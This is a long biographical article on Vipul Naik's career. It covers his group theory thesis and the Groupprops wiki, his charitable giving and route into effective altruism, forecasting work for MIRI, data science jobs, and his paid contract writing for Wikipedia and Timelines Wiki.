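# Vipul Naik's career, from mathematics and subject wikis to data projects for effective altruism

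## Mathematics training, Groupprops and the subject wikis

Vipul Naik, born in Delhi in 1986, is a mathematician turned data scientist who has built public reference websites since 2006. The early ones cover group theory and other academic subjects. A later one records who gives money to which causes, and is useful to people who study effective altruism and AI safety. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. AI safety is the field that works to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Much of Naik's work fits the term "legibility", which Naik describes as "bringing the world more within our understanding". *My somewhat unusual Q4 2021 donation* uses the term to praise GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes detailed reviews and recommends a few top charities.

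Most of the public record of Naik's career comes from his own extensive writing about it. In *Key life events*, he reports winning silver medals for India at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students, in 2003 and 2004. He then earned a degree in mathematics and computer science at Chennai Mathematical Institute (2004–2007) and a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Chicago (2007–2013). The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Vipul Naik* entry also lists the Chicago doctorate, along with the thesis title and his adviser, George Glauberman.

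### The thesis

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. The order often matters. For example, turning a square and then flipping it can give a different result from flipping it and then turning it. Groups in which order never matters are called abelian, and mathematicians have classified all the finite ones. Non-abelian groups are much harder to work with.

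*Lazard Correspondence up to Isoclinism* (Naik, 2013) extends a method for making some questions about groups easier. The mathematician Michel Lazard found a correspondence between certain groups and certain Lie rings, so a question about one can be turned into a question about the other. A Lie ring has two operations where a group has one. Its addition captures the abelian part of the group, and its bracket records whatever depends on the order of multiplication.

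Lazard's dictionary covers only groups that are fairly close to abelian. The usual measure of closeness uses the commutator, [a, b] = aba⁻¹b⁻¹, which equals the identity exactly when ab = ba. One takes all the commutators in a group, then the commutators of those with the group's elements, and so on. The group's nilpotency class is the number of rounds until only the identity is left, so an abelian group has class at most 1. For a finite p-group, whose size is a power of a prime p, the dictionary typically works up to class p − 1.

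Naik's version works up to class p, but it is less precise, because it pairs whole families of groups with whole families of Lie rings. The members of a family are "isoclinic", which means roughly that their commutators follow the same pattern. With p = 2, Lazard's dictionary covers only abelian groups, while Naik's also covers groups of class 2, such as the group of eight symmetries of a square. Naik's version does not distinguish that group from the quaternion group, a different group of eight elements that is isoclinic to it.

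The proof uses the Schur multiplier, an abelian group that governs how one can enlarge a given group by adding a subgroup whose elements commute with everything. Naik proves that a group and a Lie ring matched by the Lazard correspondence have the same Schur multiplier. Eick, Horn and Zandi had suggested a version of this for finite p-groups in 2012. The thesis runs to more than 460 pages, mostly because Naik had to bring together background that other authors had treated separately. In *Thesis*, Naik admits being short of time for proofreading and notes that a MathOverflow user disproved one of the thesis's side conjectures in 2016.

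### How Groupprops works

Naik started Groupprops, the Group Properties Wiki, in December 2006, while he was an undergraduate in Chennai. According to the history page of Subject Wikis, the umbrella site, Groupprops was on two outside wiki hosts before Naik moved it in May 2008 to subwiki.org, a domain he had bought that March. It runs on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, but has always had far fewer editors than Wikipedia. In *User:Vipul*, Naik calls it "my brainchild" and names no other main contributor. The front page of Groupprops gives a count of more than 8,000 articles and still has the label "beta".

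Groupprops' *Property-theoretic paradigm* describes the wiki's organising idea. A property sorts a collection of things into those that have it and those that lack it, as "prime" sorts the whole numbers. On this view, much of a theory consists of the relations between properties, so Naik gives those relations their own pages. *Characteristic implies normal* covers one implication between two properties of subgroups, and *Normal not implies characteristic* states that the converse is false.

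Particular groups get the same treatment. Textbook authors usually develop an example only as far as the point at hand requires. In *Thinking through value propositions*, a December 2010 post on the Subject Wikis Blog, Naik explained that the wiki had first focused on proofs of general statements and had then shifted towards setting out each example "in full, gory detail" on a self-contained page that links to the general facts.

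A subgroup is a group inside a larger one. A subgroup H of a group G is normal if ghg⁻¹ lies in H for every h in H and every g in G. In other words, if you undo g, apply h and then redo g, the result is still in H. If H is normal in K, and K is normal in G, H need not be normal in G, but students are well known for assuming that it must be.

Groupprops' *Normality is not transitive* refutes this with the dihedral group G of order 8, the symmetries of a square. Here e is the operation that does nothing, a is a quarter turn, and x is the reflection in one diagonal. The eight symmetries are e, a, a², a³, x, ax, a²x and a³x, where xax⁻¹ = a⁻¹. Let K be the subgroup {e, x, a², a²x} and H the subgroup {e, x}.

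- H is normal in K, because K is abelian and every subgroup of an abelian group is normal.
- K is normal in G, because K has exactly half the elements of G, and a subgroup of that size is always normal.
- H is not normal in G, because axa⁻¹ = a²x, which is not in H. Geometrically, turning the square back, reflecting it in one diagonal and turning it forward again amounts to reflecting it in the other diagonal.

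The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *T-group* entry confirms that no smaller group works as an example. Naik's page also explains the general construction behind the example, which takes two copies of any group with more than one element and adds an operation that swaps them. Each copy is normal in the pair, and the pair is normal in the whole, but the swap carries one copy onto the other, so neither copy is normal in the whole. Starting with two copies of a two-element group gives the dihedral group. The page includes code for checking all this in GAP, a computer algebra program for groups.

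A banner at the top classifies the fact under transitivity. Naik calls transitivity a "metaproperty", a property that a property of subgroups may have or lack, and normality lacks it. The banner links to other metaproperties that subgroup properties satisfy or fail, and to more facts about normal subgroups and about transitivity.

Further down, the page covers characteristic subgroups, which would repair the failed statement. An automorphism of a group is a rearrangement of its elements that preserves the way they combine. A subgroup is normal if every automorphism of the form h ↦ ghg⁻¹ maps it to itself, and characteristic if every automorphism does. Groupprops' *Characteristic of normal implies normal* proves that if H is characteristic in K, and K is normal in G, then H is normal in G. Since K is normal in G, k ↦ gkg⁻¹ maps K to itself and is therefore an automorphism of K. Since H is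 characteristic in K, that automorphism also maps H to itself. Naik sets the proof out in a table, with columns for the facts, given data and earlier steps that each line uses. In the square, {e, x} is not characteristic in K because K has automorphisms that exchange x with a². Another linked page proves that no weaker condition on H inside K would guarantee that H is normal in G.

Groupprops' *Subgroup structure of dihedral group:D8* tabulates all ten subgroups, six of them normal, and Groupprops' *Non-normal subgroups of dihedral group:D8* covers the other four separately. A reader who wants one fact about one group will find it worked out, with references to standard textbooks, but a beginner can easily get lost. Naik has acknowledged this. Groupprops' *Structure* describes the wiki as "very fragmented", and in a 2011 post on the Subject Wikis Blog, Naik wrote of seeing questions on a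 mathematics forum whose answers were already on Groupprops "but somewhat hard to find".

### The other subject wikis

Naik extended the format to neighbouring parts of mathematics in 2007 and to economics and physics in 2009. Subject Wikis lists twelve wikis, with minimum page counts and 2016 pageviews from Google Analytics. Pageview counts from MediaWiki's own logs are two to three times higher.

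| Wiki | Subject | Created | Pages (at least) | Pageviews, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groupprops | Group theory | Dec 2006 | 7,200 | 931,796 |
| Commalg | Commutative algebra | Jan 2007 | 400 | 13,287 |
| Diffgeom | Differential geometry | Feb 2007 | 400 | 5,527 |
| Topospaces | Topology | May 2007 | 600 | 107,635 |
| Market | Markets, choices and prices | Jan 2009 | 100 | 146,678 |
| Mech | Classical mechanics | Jan 2009 | 50 | 52,409 |
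| Number | Number theory | Mar 2009 | 200 | 7,950 |
| Calculus | Calculus | Aug 2011 | 200 | 203,083 |
| Cellbio | Cell biology | Sep 2011 | 30 | 1,327 |
| Learning | Learning and teaching | Sep 2013 | 25 | 3,774 |
| Demography | Demography | Sep 2013 | 191 | 3,594 |
| Devec | Development economics | Feb 2014 | 21 | Not recorded |

Groupprops accounts for a little under two thirds of the recorded views, but the small wikis on first-year university subjects drew far more views per page. Market drew something like 1,500 views a page and Calculus about 1,000, compared with roughly 130 for Groupprops and about 30 for Commalg. Naik had worked mostly on a subject with comparatively few students. Every wiki except Groupprops has the status "alpha", and seven of the twelve were no longer gaining content when Naik drew up the list. An early *About* page by Naik also names four wikis, including ones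 on category theory and measure theory, that did not last long enough to appear on the later list.

### Readers and critics

Readership grew quickly. Google Analytics recorded 17,000 pageviews for Groupprops between May and December 2008, 99,000 in 2009 and 226,000 in 2010. Naik reports in *Subject wikis* that all the subject wikis together received over one million pageviews in 2013 and a little over 1.2 million in 2014. Readers also spent over a million minutes on the sites in 2013. If both 2013 totals were close to a million, readers averaged about a minute per page, as one would expect of people looking something up.

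Evidence that others use Groupprops is scattered. In April 2011 Naik was pleased to find a reply that referred to it on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. The *Characteristic subgroups* page of agda-unimath, a library of computer-checked mathematics, links to the Groupprops article alongside those on Wikidata and Wikipedia. *Groupprops* (2021), an entry on nLab, a wiki popular with category theorists, describes the site in one line as a public wiki on group theory. Specialists evidently find Groupprops convenient for referring people to definitions, but such links are weak evidence of its quality.

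The known criticism of the project comes through Naik himself, who reported in a March 2009 post on the Subject Wikis Blog (2009) that several acquaintances found it extremely ambitious and thought it needed more people and better ways of measuring success. They were right that it needed more people. Naik's user page lists many tasks waiting for one person, including a software upgrade that is "long overdue", lists that do not display in full, mathematical symbols that do not render properly and unanswered emails from readers. The list also mentions unfinished material in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so Naik has evidently returned to the wiki in recent years.

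Naik was more worried about errors. *Graduate experience* describes Naik finding embarrassing mistakes on Groupprops in 2011, when hundreds of people were reading it every day and a single faulty page might have had over a thousand views. Naik checked all the important pages, corrected any errors found, started a public error log, and gave readers a way to report mistakes.

### What the wiki cost the doctorate

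Naik took on no teaching in the summer of 2011 in order to concentrate on research, but spent much of the time adding to Groupprops and exploring whatever questions in group theory seemed interesting. Naik judged that this worked "in some sense" but brought no deep progress on any specific question. Such broad learning suits a reference work better than a doctorate, which requires sustained attention to one hard problem.

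Naik (2013), answering *Why did you leave academia?* on Quora, recalled having many very small results and a few big unproved conjectures by late in the fifth year, but nothing worth publishing. Naik estimated that a full-scale attempt at publishable work had a less than even chance of success, and chose to write up something already proved, finish the degree and leave academia. The proofs were harder than expected and took until December 2013. By then, Naik later wrote, "approximately zero" people cared about the result, while Groupprops had drawn between 1.8 and 6 million pageviews, depending on the counter.

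Pageviews and theorems can't be compared at any fixed rate, and a million one-minute visits may add up to less understanding than the figure suggests. Still, the wiki looks like the better use of those years for a student who was going to leave academia anyway. It may not have been the main cause of the trouble either. Naik also blamed a shortage of colleagues in an unfashionable field and a growing doubt that pure mathematics did much good in the world. In the spring of 2012, again free of teaching, Naik divided the time between Groupprops, a series of mathematics videos and a new website arguing for open borders. Without the wiki, the hours might well have gone to the other two. Naik also credits the work on Groupprops with helping "somewhat" with the research that became the thesis.

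## Data science jobs and the route into effective altruism

Naik came to effective altruism as a donor. His graduate stipend in Chicago left money to spare, and in the autumn of 2007 he began giving small amounts of it away. The fullest account of what followed is Naik's *Donation history*, which he reconstructed later "as best as I can". It gives these amounts up to the end of 2013:

| Period | Recipient | Amount |
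|---|---|---|
| Oct 2007 – May 2008 | Wikimedia Foundation and four others | $200 |
| Jul 2008 – Feb 2010 | Children International | $5,135 |
| Jan – Dec 2010 | VillageReach | $8,350 |
| Sep 2010 | A study of low-cost private schools | $7,500 |
| May 2011 | The Seasteading Institute | $520 |
| Dec 2012 | GiveDirectly | $500 |

That comes to about $22,200, roughly three-quarters of it in 2010, when Naik was still a student.

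### From sponsoring children to GiveWell

Naik saw his first donations, to Wikipedia's parent foundation and similar organisations, as a fair one-time payment for services he would use for life. He later began giving to Children International, a Kansas charity that matches each donor with particular children in poor countries, after coming across its street fundraisers in downtown Chicago in the summer of 2008. He read its website at home and sponsored a child for $22 a month. By the end of 2009 he was sponsoring fifteen, at $330 a month. He now attributes the decision to "poor thinking and prioritization", though he has nothing against the charity.

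In *Guest post from Vipul Naik* (2011), which GiveWell asked him to write for its blog, Naik explained that an argument by the economist Steven Landsburg had changed his mind. Landsburg held that a donor should normally give to only one charity. Suppose that $1,000 does more good at charity A than at charity B. A gift of that size is usually too small to change how much good another $1,000 would do at either charity, so the next $1,000 should go to A as well. Splitting makes sense only if the first gift is large enough to use up A's best opportunities.

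Naik first took this argument as a reason to give all his donations to Children International. He then realized that it supports giving only to the best charity, and he had no reason to think Children International was the best. He kept donating for a while because he knew of nothing better and sponsorship made it hard to stop. He later wrote that he should have stopped even before finding a replacement.

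The replacement came from an online conversation between the philosopher Peter Singer and the economist William Easterly, which Naik watched in December 2009. Singer mentioned GiveWell. In January 2010 Naik gave $1,250 to VillageReach, then GiveWell's top-rated charity, which worked on health systems in poor countries. He ended the sponsorships in February and gave VillageReach another $2,000 in May. (The guest post puts these two gifts in March and June.)

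Before giving a further $5,100 that December, Naik called Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, with some doubts. He asked whether GiveWell had enough incentive to re-examine a charity it had already ranked first, why almost all the information about VillageReach came from GiveWell or the charity itself, and why no large foundation had paid for the whole project if VillageReach was so good. Karnofsky answered, and GiveWell soon discussed the same subjects on its blog.

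In between, Naik made an exception to the one-charity rule. He reasoned that money earmarked for a single small project might determine whether it happened at all, and he gave $7,500 towards a researcher's study of low-cost private schools in the developing world. The researcher agreed to cover any overruns, and the study did go over budget. Naik believed that without his money, the study would have started a year later or not at all. The results were still unpublished as of August 2011, so his readers could not check this.

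Naik gave VillageReach nothing in 2011. GiveWell had reported in March that it still thought the charity cost-effective, but could not yet tell whether its current work would match the pilot programmes behind the original rating. VillageReach also seemed on course to raise the money it needed, so another gift might have added little. It had projected a need of just under $6 million up to 2014 and had raised about $2 million in 2010, including some $1.1 million through GiveWell's recommendation. A simpler reason, according to the donation history, is that Naik's 2010 gifts had left him short of money.

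Naik again considered what one more gift would change when he made his next two donations, both small. He gave $520 to the Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating communities as a way to experiment with government, mainly to compensate it for the time its staff had spent answering his questions. He gave $500 to GiveDirectly, which hands cash to poor households, to offset an imbalance he expected in other people's giving. GiveWell wanted donors to divide their money among its top three charities in the ratio 7:2:1, with the Against Malaria Foundation first and GiveDirectly second. Naik expected donors to give GiveDirectly less than its share because its approach was less tested, and to give the Against Malaria Foundation more than it could soon spend. By his account both things happened, and GiveWell took the malaria charity off its list in 2013 over doubts that it could use more money.

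### Open borders and a missed job at GiveWell

Besides donating, Naik became an ombudsman for GiveWell in about August 2011, a position that had lapsed by 2016, and regularly sent the organisation questions and suggestions, according to his *GiveWell* page. In October 2012 he talked to Karnofsky about freedom of movement, which had become Naik's own cause.

Naik had started the website Open Borders: The Case that March, influenced by the blogging of the economist Bryan Caplan. It was his first site to organise the arguments on a public question. Its readership grew quickly, but Naik later had mixed feelings about how. He would do a little research, publish, collect reactions and move on, and he came to see the resulting growth as "borrowed against a future time" when there would be more substance behind it. David Bennion wrote in a grant proposal that the site was one of the things that led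 him to found the Free Migration Project, a legal and advocacy group in Philadelphia.

In the spring of 2013, Jonah Sinick, a mathematician on GiveWell's staff whom Naik knew from its mailing list, encouraged him to apply for a job there after his doctorate. Naik spoke to Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of GiveWell, and received a take-home assignment. GiveWell had told him that it planned to hire three people and was in no hurry, so he took his time, and it filled all three positions before he submitted the assignment. Sinick left GiveWell at about the same time. Working with Sinick had been much of the job's appeal, so Naik did not pursue it further, although he thinks persistence might have worked.

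### Cognito Mentoring

Naik and Sinick worked together anyway on Cognito Mentoring, a free advice service for intellectually curious students. They announced it on 28 December 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. Within a few months, just under a hundred people had written to them, including Issa Rice, who later became Naik's main contract worker. More than fifty had substantive exchanges with them. The pair also wrote a few dozen blog posts and an information wiki. Naik recalls in *People* that they had put the project on standby by May 2014.

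*Moving on from Cognito Mentoring* (Naik, 2014) gives the reasons. The first was that Naik thought the service had already reached most of the students who would readily listen, and the wiki was drawing only about a hundred pageviews a day. When a reader asked whether this cast doubt on other organisations that train or advise people, Naik replied that 80,000 Hours advises people who are about to choose a job, so good advice can help them at once. Cognito's students were often years from working, and most would have forgotten the advice by then. Such a service needs a very large audience, and Naik and Sinick had no clear plan for finding one.

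The work also brought in no steady income, because the students could not pay and approaches to philanthropists produced only a few leads for small grants. One commenter told Naik and Sinick to learn from the test-preparation industry and sell to parents, who already spend thousands of dollars on such services. They had considered charging and decided against it. According to another commenter, Sinick worried that teenagers resist what their parents choose for them. A tutor in the same discussion partly agreed with both sides, saying that parents had never objected to the general advice he gave alongside exam practice, but that the exam practice was what they were paying for.

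The sharpest criticism concerned the wiki. A reader called Villiam needed four clicks to get from the front page to the page on the benefits of learning chemistry, which was almost empty. He thought Naik and Sinick had built a grand structure to fill in later, and should have arranged the pages around the material they had. Groupprops is also hard to navigate, but its pages are mostly finished.

Naik said they would reconsider if the wiki reached thousands of pageviews a day. In the meantime, both men wanted jobs in technology, partly because students kept asking about careers in the field and neither of them had worked in it.

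### Forecasting for MIRI

While Cognito was running, Naik lived on savings and contract work. Some of the work was for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. He started on 15 January 2014 under its director, Luke Muehlhauser, on Sinick's recommendation, and stopped that summer. (One of Naik's pages gives July, another August.)

Naik lists two projects in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*. One was a quick estimate of how the world's computing power is distributed, which Muehlhauser turned into a post on MIRI's blog in February 2014. The other was a survey of forecasting in many fields, from climate science to rare disasters, for lessons on predicting the progress of AI. Naik published the survey as a series on LessWrong. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* (Naik, 2014) opens with a warning that MIRI had not formally vetted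 it.

The last post in the series, *Tentative tips for people engaged in an exercise that…* (Naik, 2014), applies the lessons to AI. Naik leans on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that political experts often forecast little better than chance, that even the good ones rarely beat a simple extrapolation of the trend, and that they misjudge how reliable they are. Naik's complaint about AI forecasters was that they were insular. They seldom looked at forecasting in other fields, and the usual excuses were that computing is a special case and that Moore's law had held for so long. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.)

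He also doubted that forecasting was the right tool, and thought scenario analysis might work better when uncertainty is large and the horizon is long. An analyst using it describes several quite different futures and asks how to prepare for each, without trying to pick the most likely. He advised people who did want to forecast to start with simple models and ask experts to review them. He also urged people to write down predictions when they make them, with their full reasoning, because a model built later to "predict" the past is a poor test when its builder already knows what happened.

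Naik wrote this survey as a newcomer. He called his research on the separate fields "rather superficial" and admitted he had read only summaries of two of the standard books, one of them Tetlock's. The advice is sensible, but it contains no forecast of AI. Naik later doubted that MIRI would still pay for such work, because it had narrowed its research to mathematics. He thought the closest successor was AI Impacts, a project his friend Katja Grace had started in 2014 with his encouragement.

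### The 2016 forecasts

Two years later Naik did write down some predictions for the next 10 to 15 years, in *Some background beliefs (July/August 2016)*, with the caveat that the beliefs were "not particularly rigorous". He mainly expected no major disruption, for better or worse. He thought rich countries would improve slowly and steadily, and poor countries would keep catching up.

Much of this rested on Naik's view that Moore's law was ending. He thought further improvement was getting technically harder, and most people's devices were already good enough, so fewer people would pay for the next model. He expected progress to slow to the pace of improvement in washing machines and refrigerators. Companies with many servers would keep pushing for better performance, but he expected their gains to come mostly from better software and cleverer management of existing machines. He also expected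 investment in general to slow as population growth and automatic technical progress faded.

He thought the most exciting development would be autonomous machines in vehicles and factories. He expected most of the progress to come from more data and from people finally carrying out what they roughly knew how to do. The initial cost, he thought, would slow the adoption of autonomous vehicles, and growth would not be explosive for ten years, although by 2025 it might be clear that they were about to take off.

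The forecast for vehicles has held up well. By 2025, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities but were still a small part of traffic. The broader forecast has not held up well, because general-purpose AI systems can now hold a conversation, write software and do research. Companies are also spending enormous sums on chips and data centres to run these systems, which is nearly the opposite of a slowdown in hardware and investment.

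Many people in 2016 failed to foresee that, but Naik's confidence was odder. He described the near future as "low-variance", meaning that he saw little chance of it turning out very differently. He offered no second scenario in case it did, although he had recommended that precaution to AI forecasters in 2014. The post also does not mention the risk of catastrophe from AI, the subject that had led MIRI to hire him. Naik has discussed AI risk with Carl Shulman, a researcher well known in effective altruism, but does not say what either of them concluded.

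### LiftIgniter and after

Naik's first full-time job began on 18 August 2014 at LiftIgniter, a start-up for which he had already done some contract work. Its software used machine learning to choose which articles or products a website should recommend to each visitor. Naik designed and improved the algorithms, wrote code, helped customers and coordinated other employees' work. In *LiftIgniter experience*, he admits he had wondered whether he could adjust to a regular job after years of setting his own hours. He stayed until another company bought the firm. By then, LiftIgniter had spent part of its first funding, become barely profitable and raised a larger round.

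He also drew on the job to write guides for wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, on cutting the cost of renting servers and storage from Amazon. He says the work deepened his existing interest in how people measure web traffic.

The buyer was the Maven Coalition, a media company later renamed The Arena Group. Naik became its employee in February 2020. According to a profile on Weekday, a recruiting site, he kept working mainly on the LiftIgniter product and in 2021 took on other projects, mostly to make web pages load faster.

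In April 2022 Naik went part-time at The Arena Group to become head of data science at Equator Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that Sinick had co-founded and was running. He moved to Equator full-time that October. According to Naik's *The Arena Group (return)*, the company's leaders decided after feedback on his performance that he would not be a good long-term fit. He left on Friday, 3 March 2023, and returned to The Arena Group the following Monday.

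Naik's job at The Arena Group is the latest he lists, and Longterm Wiki's copy of his *Biography*, saved in April 2026, still names the company as his employer. He returned part-time and accepted a lower income, partly to have more time for work "of direct social value".

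## Paid contract work and Timelines Wiki

Soon after taking his first full-time job, Naik began paying other people to do the kind of work he did on his own websites. Since 2015 he has paid freelancers for research, writing, data entry and coding, which he calls contract work. He reported spending a total of $75,000 by January 2018 and $115,000 by that December. *Contract work* gives a later total of about $175,000 by December 2021. His spending fell from roughly $40,000 in 2018 to an average of about $20,000 a year over the next three years.

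The task list in *Contract work (all tasks) for Vipul Naik* adds about $20,300 between January 2022 and March 2024. An outside grant programme paid at least $5,140 of that, so Naik's own spending had probably reached about $190,000 by then, plus any further stipends. (A stipend, in his records, is money for a worker that is not tied to a listed task.)

### Workers and payments

Naik found his workers mostly through people he already knew. Issa Rice, the student who had written to Cognito Mentoring, began contract work in 2015 after Naik approached him on Facebook. Sebastian Sanchez, who lives in Resistencia, Argentina, was already Naik's Facebook friend when he saw a call for writers on the site in April 2016. That summer a university friend of Rice's recruited a group of high-school students, but none of them continued into the autumn. A second public call in December 2016 brought in no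 new writers. By the end of 2021 Rice and Sanchez were the main active workers.

Most tasks have a fixed price or an hourly rate. Naik publishes each task on his contract work site, with the worker's name, the payer, the amount and usually a note on the work. For example, *Contract work related to topic Data for Vipul Naik* records that Rice earned $60 in March 2025 for five hours on a script to process nutrition data, and links to the code. Some entries are tiny, such as 23 cents for a minute that Rice spent on a database in 2023.

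Naik's payment page for Rice gives a total of $79,996 up to June 2025:

| Year | Listed tasks | Stipends | Total, with commissions and royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1,317 | $0 | $2,063 |
| 2016 | $6,253 | $13,050 | $19,627 |
| 2017 | $9,679 | $17,654 | $27,405 |
| 2018 | $7,861 | $10,397 | $18,288 |
| 2019 | $3,163 | $1,792 | $5,030 |
| 2020 | $1,539 | $1,233 | $2,795 |
| 2021 | $903 | $449 | $1,352 |
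| 2022 | $896 | $428 | $1,325 |
| 2023 | $772 | $432 | $1,204 |
| 2024 | $324 | $73 | $397 |
| 2025, to June | $232 | $279 | $511 |

(The 2016 figures include $9,360 in stipends that Naik deferred to 2017.)

Rice also helped recruit and manage other workers, and earned about $1,100 in commissions. Just over half of that was commission on royalties, which seem to be payments based on pageviews. A few other people and organisations paid for $1,789 of Rice's listed tasks. One was Peter Hurford, a donor active in effective altruism, for whom Naik handled the payments.

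Rice received more in stipends ($45,787) than for listed tasks ($32,939), so the task list alone greatly understates the cost of his work. The listed tasks include $5,849 for Timelines Wiki, $4,333 for the Donations List Website, $4,146 for Wikipedia and $500 for AI Watch. If the stipends supported these projects in the same proportions, each project cost more than twice the listed amount.

The hourly rates were low by American standards. Rice charged $9.50 an hour in 2022 and $11.50 in 2023, often for programming, and Sanchez received $9 an hour for data entry. Both have still spoken well of the arrangement. Rice liked being paid to learn about new subjects, and Sanchez wrote that such intellectual work "would have been unthinkable in this remote town of Argentina". In a LinkedIn recommendation, Naik praised Rice for resisting unreasonable projects and suggesting better ones. All three had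 a stake in the arrangement, but Rice and Sanchez both stayed for years.

### Research before donating

Naik explained why he was paying for this work in *Looking for Wikipedia article writers (topics include many of interest to effective altruists)*, his April 2016 call for writers. He most wanted to fund writing on global health. Three of GiveWell's four top charities worked in that field, and together they had received over $50 million in 2015. Yet Naik found very little quick reading that put global health in historical perspective. He expected such an overview to help him and others judge how much good a further donation would do.

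He also wanted to learn how global health had gone from a strange new idea to the "safe" choice for philanthropists, in case animal welfare or preventing human extinction could do the same. By December 2018 he was describing paying for contract work as a way to understand a field better before donating to it.

This is a sensible reason, but it is hard to identify a donation that the research changed. Naik worked on a timeline of immigration detention in the United States, partly to understand the field, before giving $3,000 to the Free Migration Project in January 2022. He gave because the group was the only one he clearly knew of with free movement as its core mission and because it organised the Open Borders Conference, both of which he could have known without the timeline.

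### Sponsored Wikipedia editing

Naik's first experiment, described in *Sponsored Wikipedia editing*, was a 2015 agreement with the writer Alex K. Chen. Naik paid $1 for every 1,000 views of Wikipedia pages that Chen had created before that year, and $1 for every 500 views of new ones. He normally added $25 for a new page if he had requested or approved it and it met his standards.

Chen mostly ignored Naik's suggestions and wrote about subjects that interested him, often in pages that were too short to earn the $25 but still earned money from views. Naik responded by shortening the list of topics, raising prices and setting deadlines. Chen earned $60 for a timeline of Reddit, a subject he already cared about. He missed the deadline for a timeline of Uber, and Naik extended it twice, lowering the price each time, from $60 to a final $35.

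In 2016 Naik cut the rates he paid for views of older pages and asked Chen to finish roughly one listed article a week. He also paid Rice, Sanchez and others by the article. Sanchez's subjects included cholera, malaria and health care in China. Rice wrote timelines of global health and deworming. Rice says in *Effective altruism* that global health was his main subject with Naik from about March 2016 until May 2017, when they moved on to infrastructure and economic growth.

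Naik's figures for 2016 include 18 timelines of diseases for $1,466 and 14 of health care for $1,381, or about $80 and $100 each. At these prices he could cover many topics, but readership was disappointing. In September 2015, 61 pages created that year drew 36,940 desktop views, or about 600 each. In September 2016, 24 pages created that year drew 4,235, or fewer than 180 each. These figures exclude people reading on phones, but a shift to phones could hardly explain such a large drop in one year.

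Naik had a particular interest in such numbers. He runs Wikipedia Views, a website that tabulates how many people read chosen Wikipedia pages. Rice's list of tasks includes $717 for work on the site.

One reader of Naik's call for writers objected to paying altruists at all, since volunteers had written Wikipedia for nothing. Naik answered that money helps when people disagree about which work matters, because someone who does not fully share his goals might still accept payment to pursue them. The reader replied that anyone can write a cheque, and that real commitment means assembling and leading a team. The experiment with Chen supports Naik. Chen chose his own subjects while he could earn money from views of any page, but he wrote what Naik wanted when Naik offered a definite price for it.

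Another reader, who had made about 2,000 edits to Wikipedia, asked how the scheme fitted Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and conflicts of interest. Naik replied that payment by itself caused no additional problems. He said he was paying only for pages he might have written himself, and that in almost all cases neither he nor the writer had a conflict of interest.

Naik offered to pay for a page on any organisation that GiveWell had considered or that had received a grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder closely linked to GiveWell. He had also given money on GiveWell's recommendation and served as its ombudsman. Pages can be accurate and still help promote a cause if a supporter of the cause chooses their subjects and pays for them.

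Naik had already had some warning, because Wikipedia had deleted a page he wrote, unpaid, on Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities. A commenter affiliated with the charity said editors deleted it partly because they found it "too positive". Naik thought the main problem was a lack of substantial coverage in independent sources, and asked for links to any criticisms he had missed.

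### The 2017 dispute

The scheme ran into serious opposition in March 2017. Wikipedia's administrators normally hold a discussion before deleting an article but can delete it immediately in a few clear-cut cases, including unambiguous promotion. An administrator called JzG used that rule against timelines of Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat and LinkedIn. Chen had written at least the Instagram and LinkedIn timelines while Naik was paying him.

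Wikipedia's *Deletion review/Log/2017 March* (2017) records the appeals. On 18 March an editor called Kingsindian argued that JzG had misused the rule. Two other administrators had already told JzG that the timelines were not unambiguous promotion, but JzG had refused to restore them. Kingsindian did not object to an ordinary deletion discussion. On 29 March another editor, Cunard, listed more deleted timelines and argued for restoring them too, since the first appeal had shown that the deletions were controversial.

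JzG had also deleted the article on GiveWell. An editor appealed against that deletion on 9 March. He conceded that people with a conflict of interest had edited the article substantially and that some of the language read as puffery, but he thought a flawed article with a notice warning readers of its slant was better than none. He said JzG agreed that GiveWell should have an article but wanted someone to rewrite it from scratch.

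The charge of promotion looks weak for the timelines, which list events at large companies that neither Naik nor his writers represented. The concern about payment was more reasonable, because other editors could not easily tell how much Naik's money had influenced dozens of articles, and checking them all would have taken volunteers a lot of time. Even if every page was accurate, Naik was wrong to think that payment would cause no additional problems.

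Editors also discussed the sponsored work on two Wikipedia noticeboards, one for conflicts of interest and one for incidents needing an administrator. Naik stopped sponsoring Wikipedia content that month. He describes the end as "abrupt", but says that much of the sponsored material is still on Wikipedia.

### Timelines Wiki

Much of the money moved to Timelines Wiki, which Rice manages on his own website with some funding from Naik. According to Naik's task list, payments for creating Wikipedia pages fell from $11,404 in 2016 to $1,578 in 2017, then to zero. Payments for creating timelines under the new system began in 2017, at $7,866, and rose to $13,531 in 2018. By March 2024, creating and updating these timelines had cost $64,359, just over half of all listed task payments.

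The main part of a Timelines Wiki page is a long table called the full timeline. Each row gives a date, a type of event and a short description with references. For instance, one row on the Pinterest page, dated 17 March 2017 and labelled "Censorship", describes the Chinese government's decision to block the site. Most of the recent pages also have a shorter "big picture" table, charts, and sample questions that readers could use the timeline to answer.

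Readers can trace a page's growth through Naik's records. In August 2023, for example, he paid Sanchez $400 to update the timeline of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Sanchez expanded the full timeline from 103 rows to 161 and added two sample questions, another chart, a data table and a summary by year, more than doubling the page's length.

Sanchez also wrote these new timelines in 2022 and 2023:

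| Timeline | Finished | Rows in full timeline | Naik's price | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Nov 2022 | 287 | $600 | $1,200 |
| FTX collapse | Dec 2022 | 173 | $710 | $710 |
| ChatGPT | Sep 2023 | 111 | $330 | $330 |
| Large language models | Oct 2023 | 132 | $430 | $430 |
| Google Bard | Dec 2023 | 46 | $170 | $170 |
| Nuclear risk | Dec 2023 | 263 | $750 | $1,500 |

Naik's prices work out to roughly $2 to $4 a row, with no extra charge for the rest of the page. They are well above the $80 to $100 he had paid on average for the health timelines on Wikipedia.

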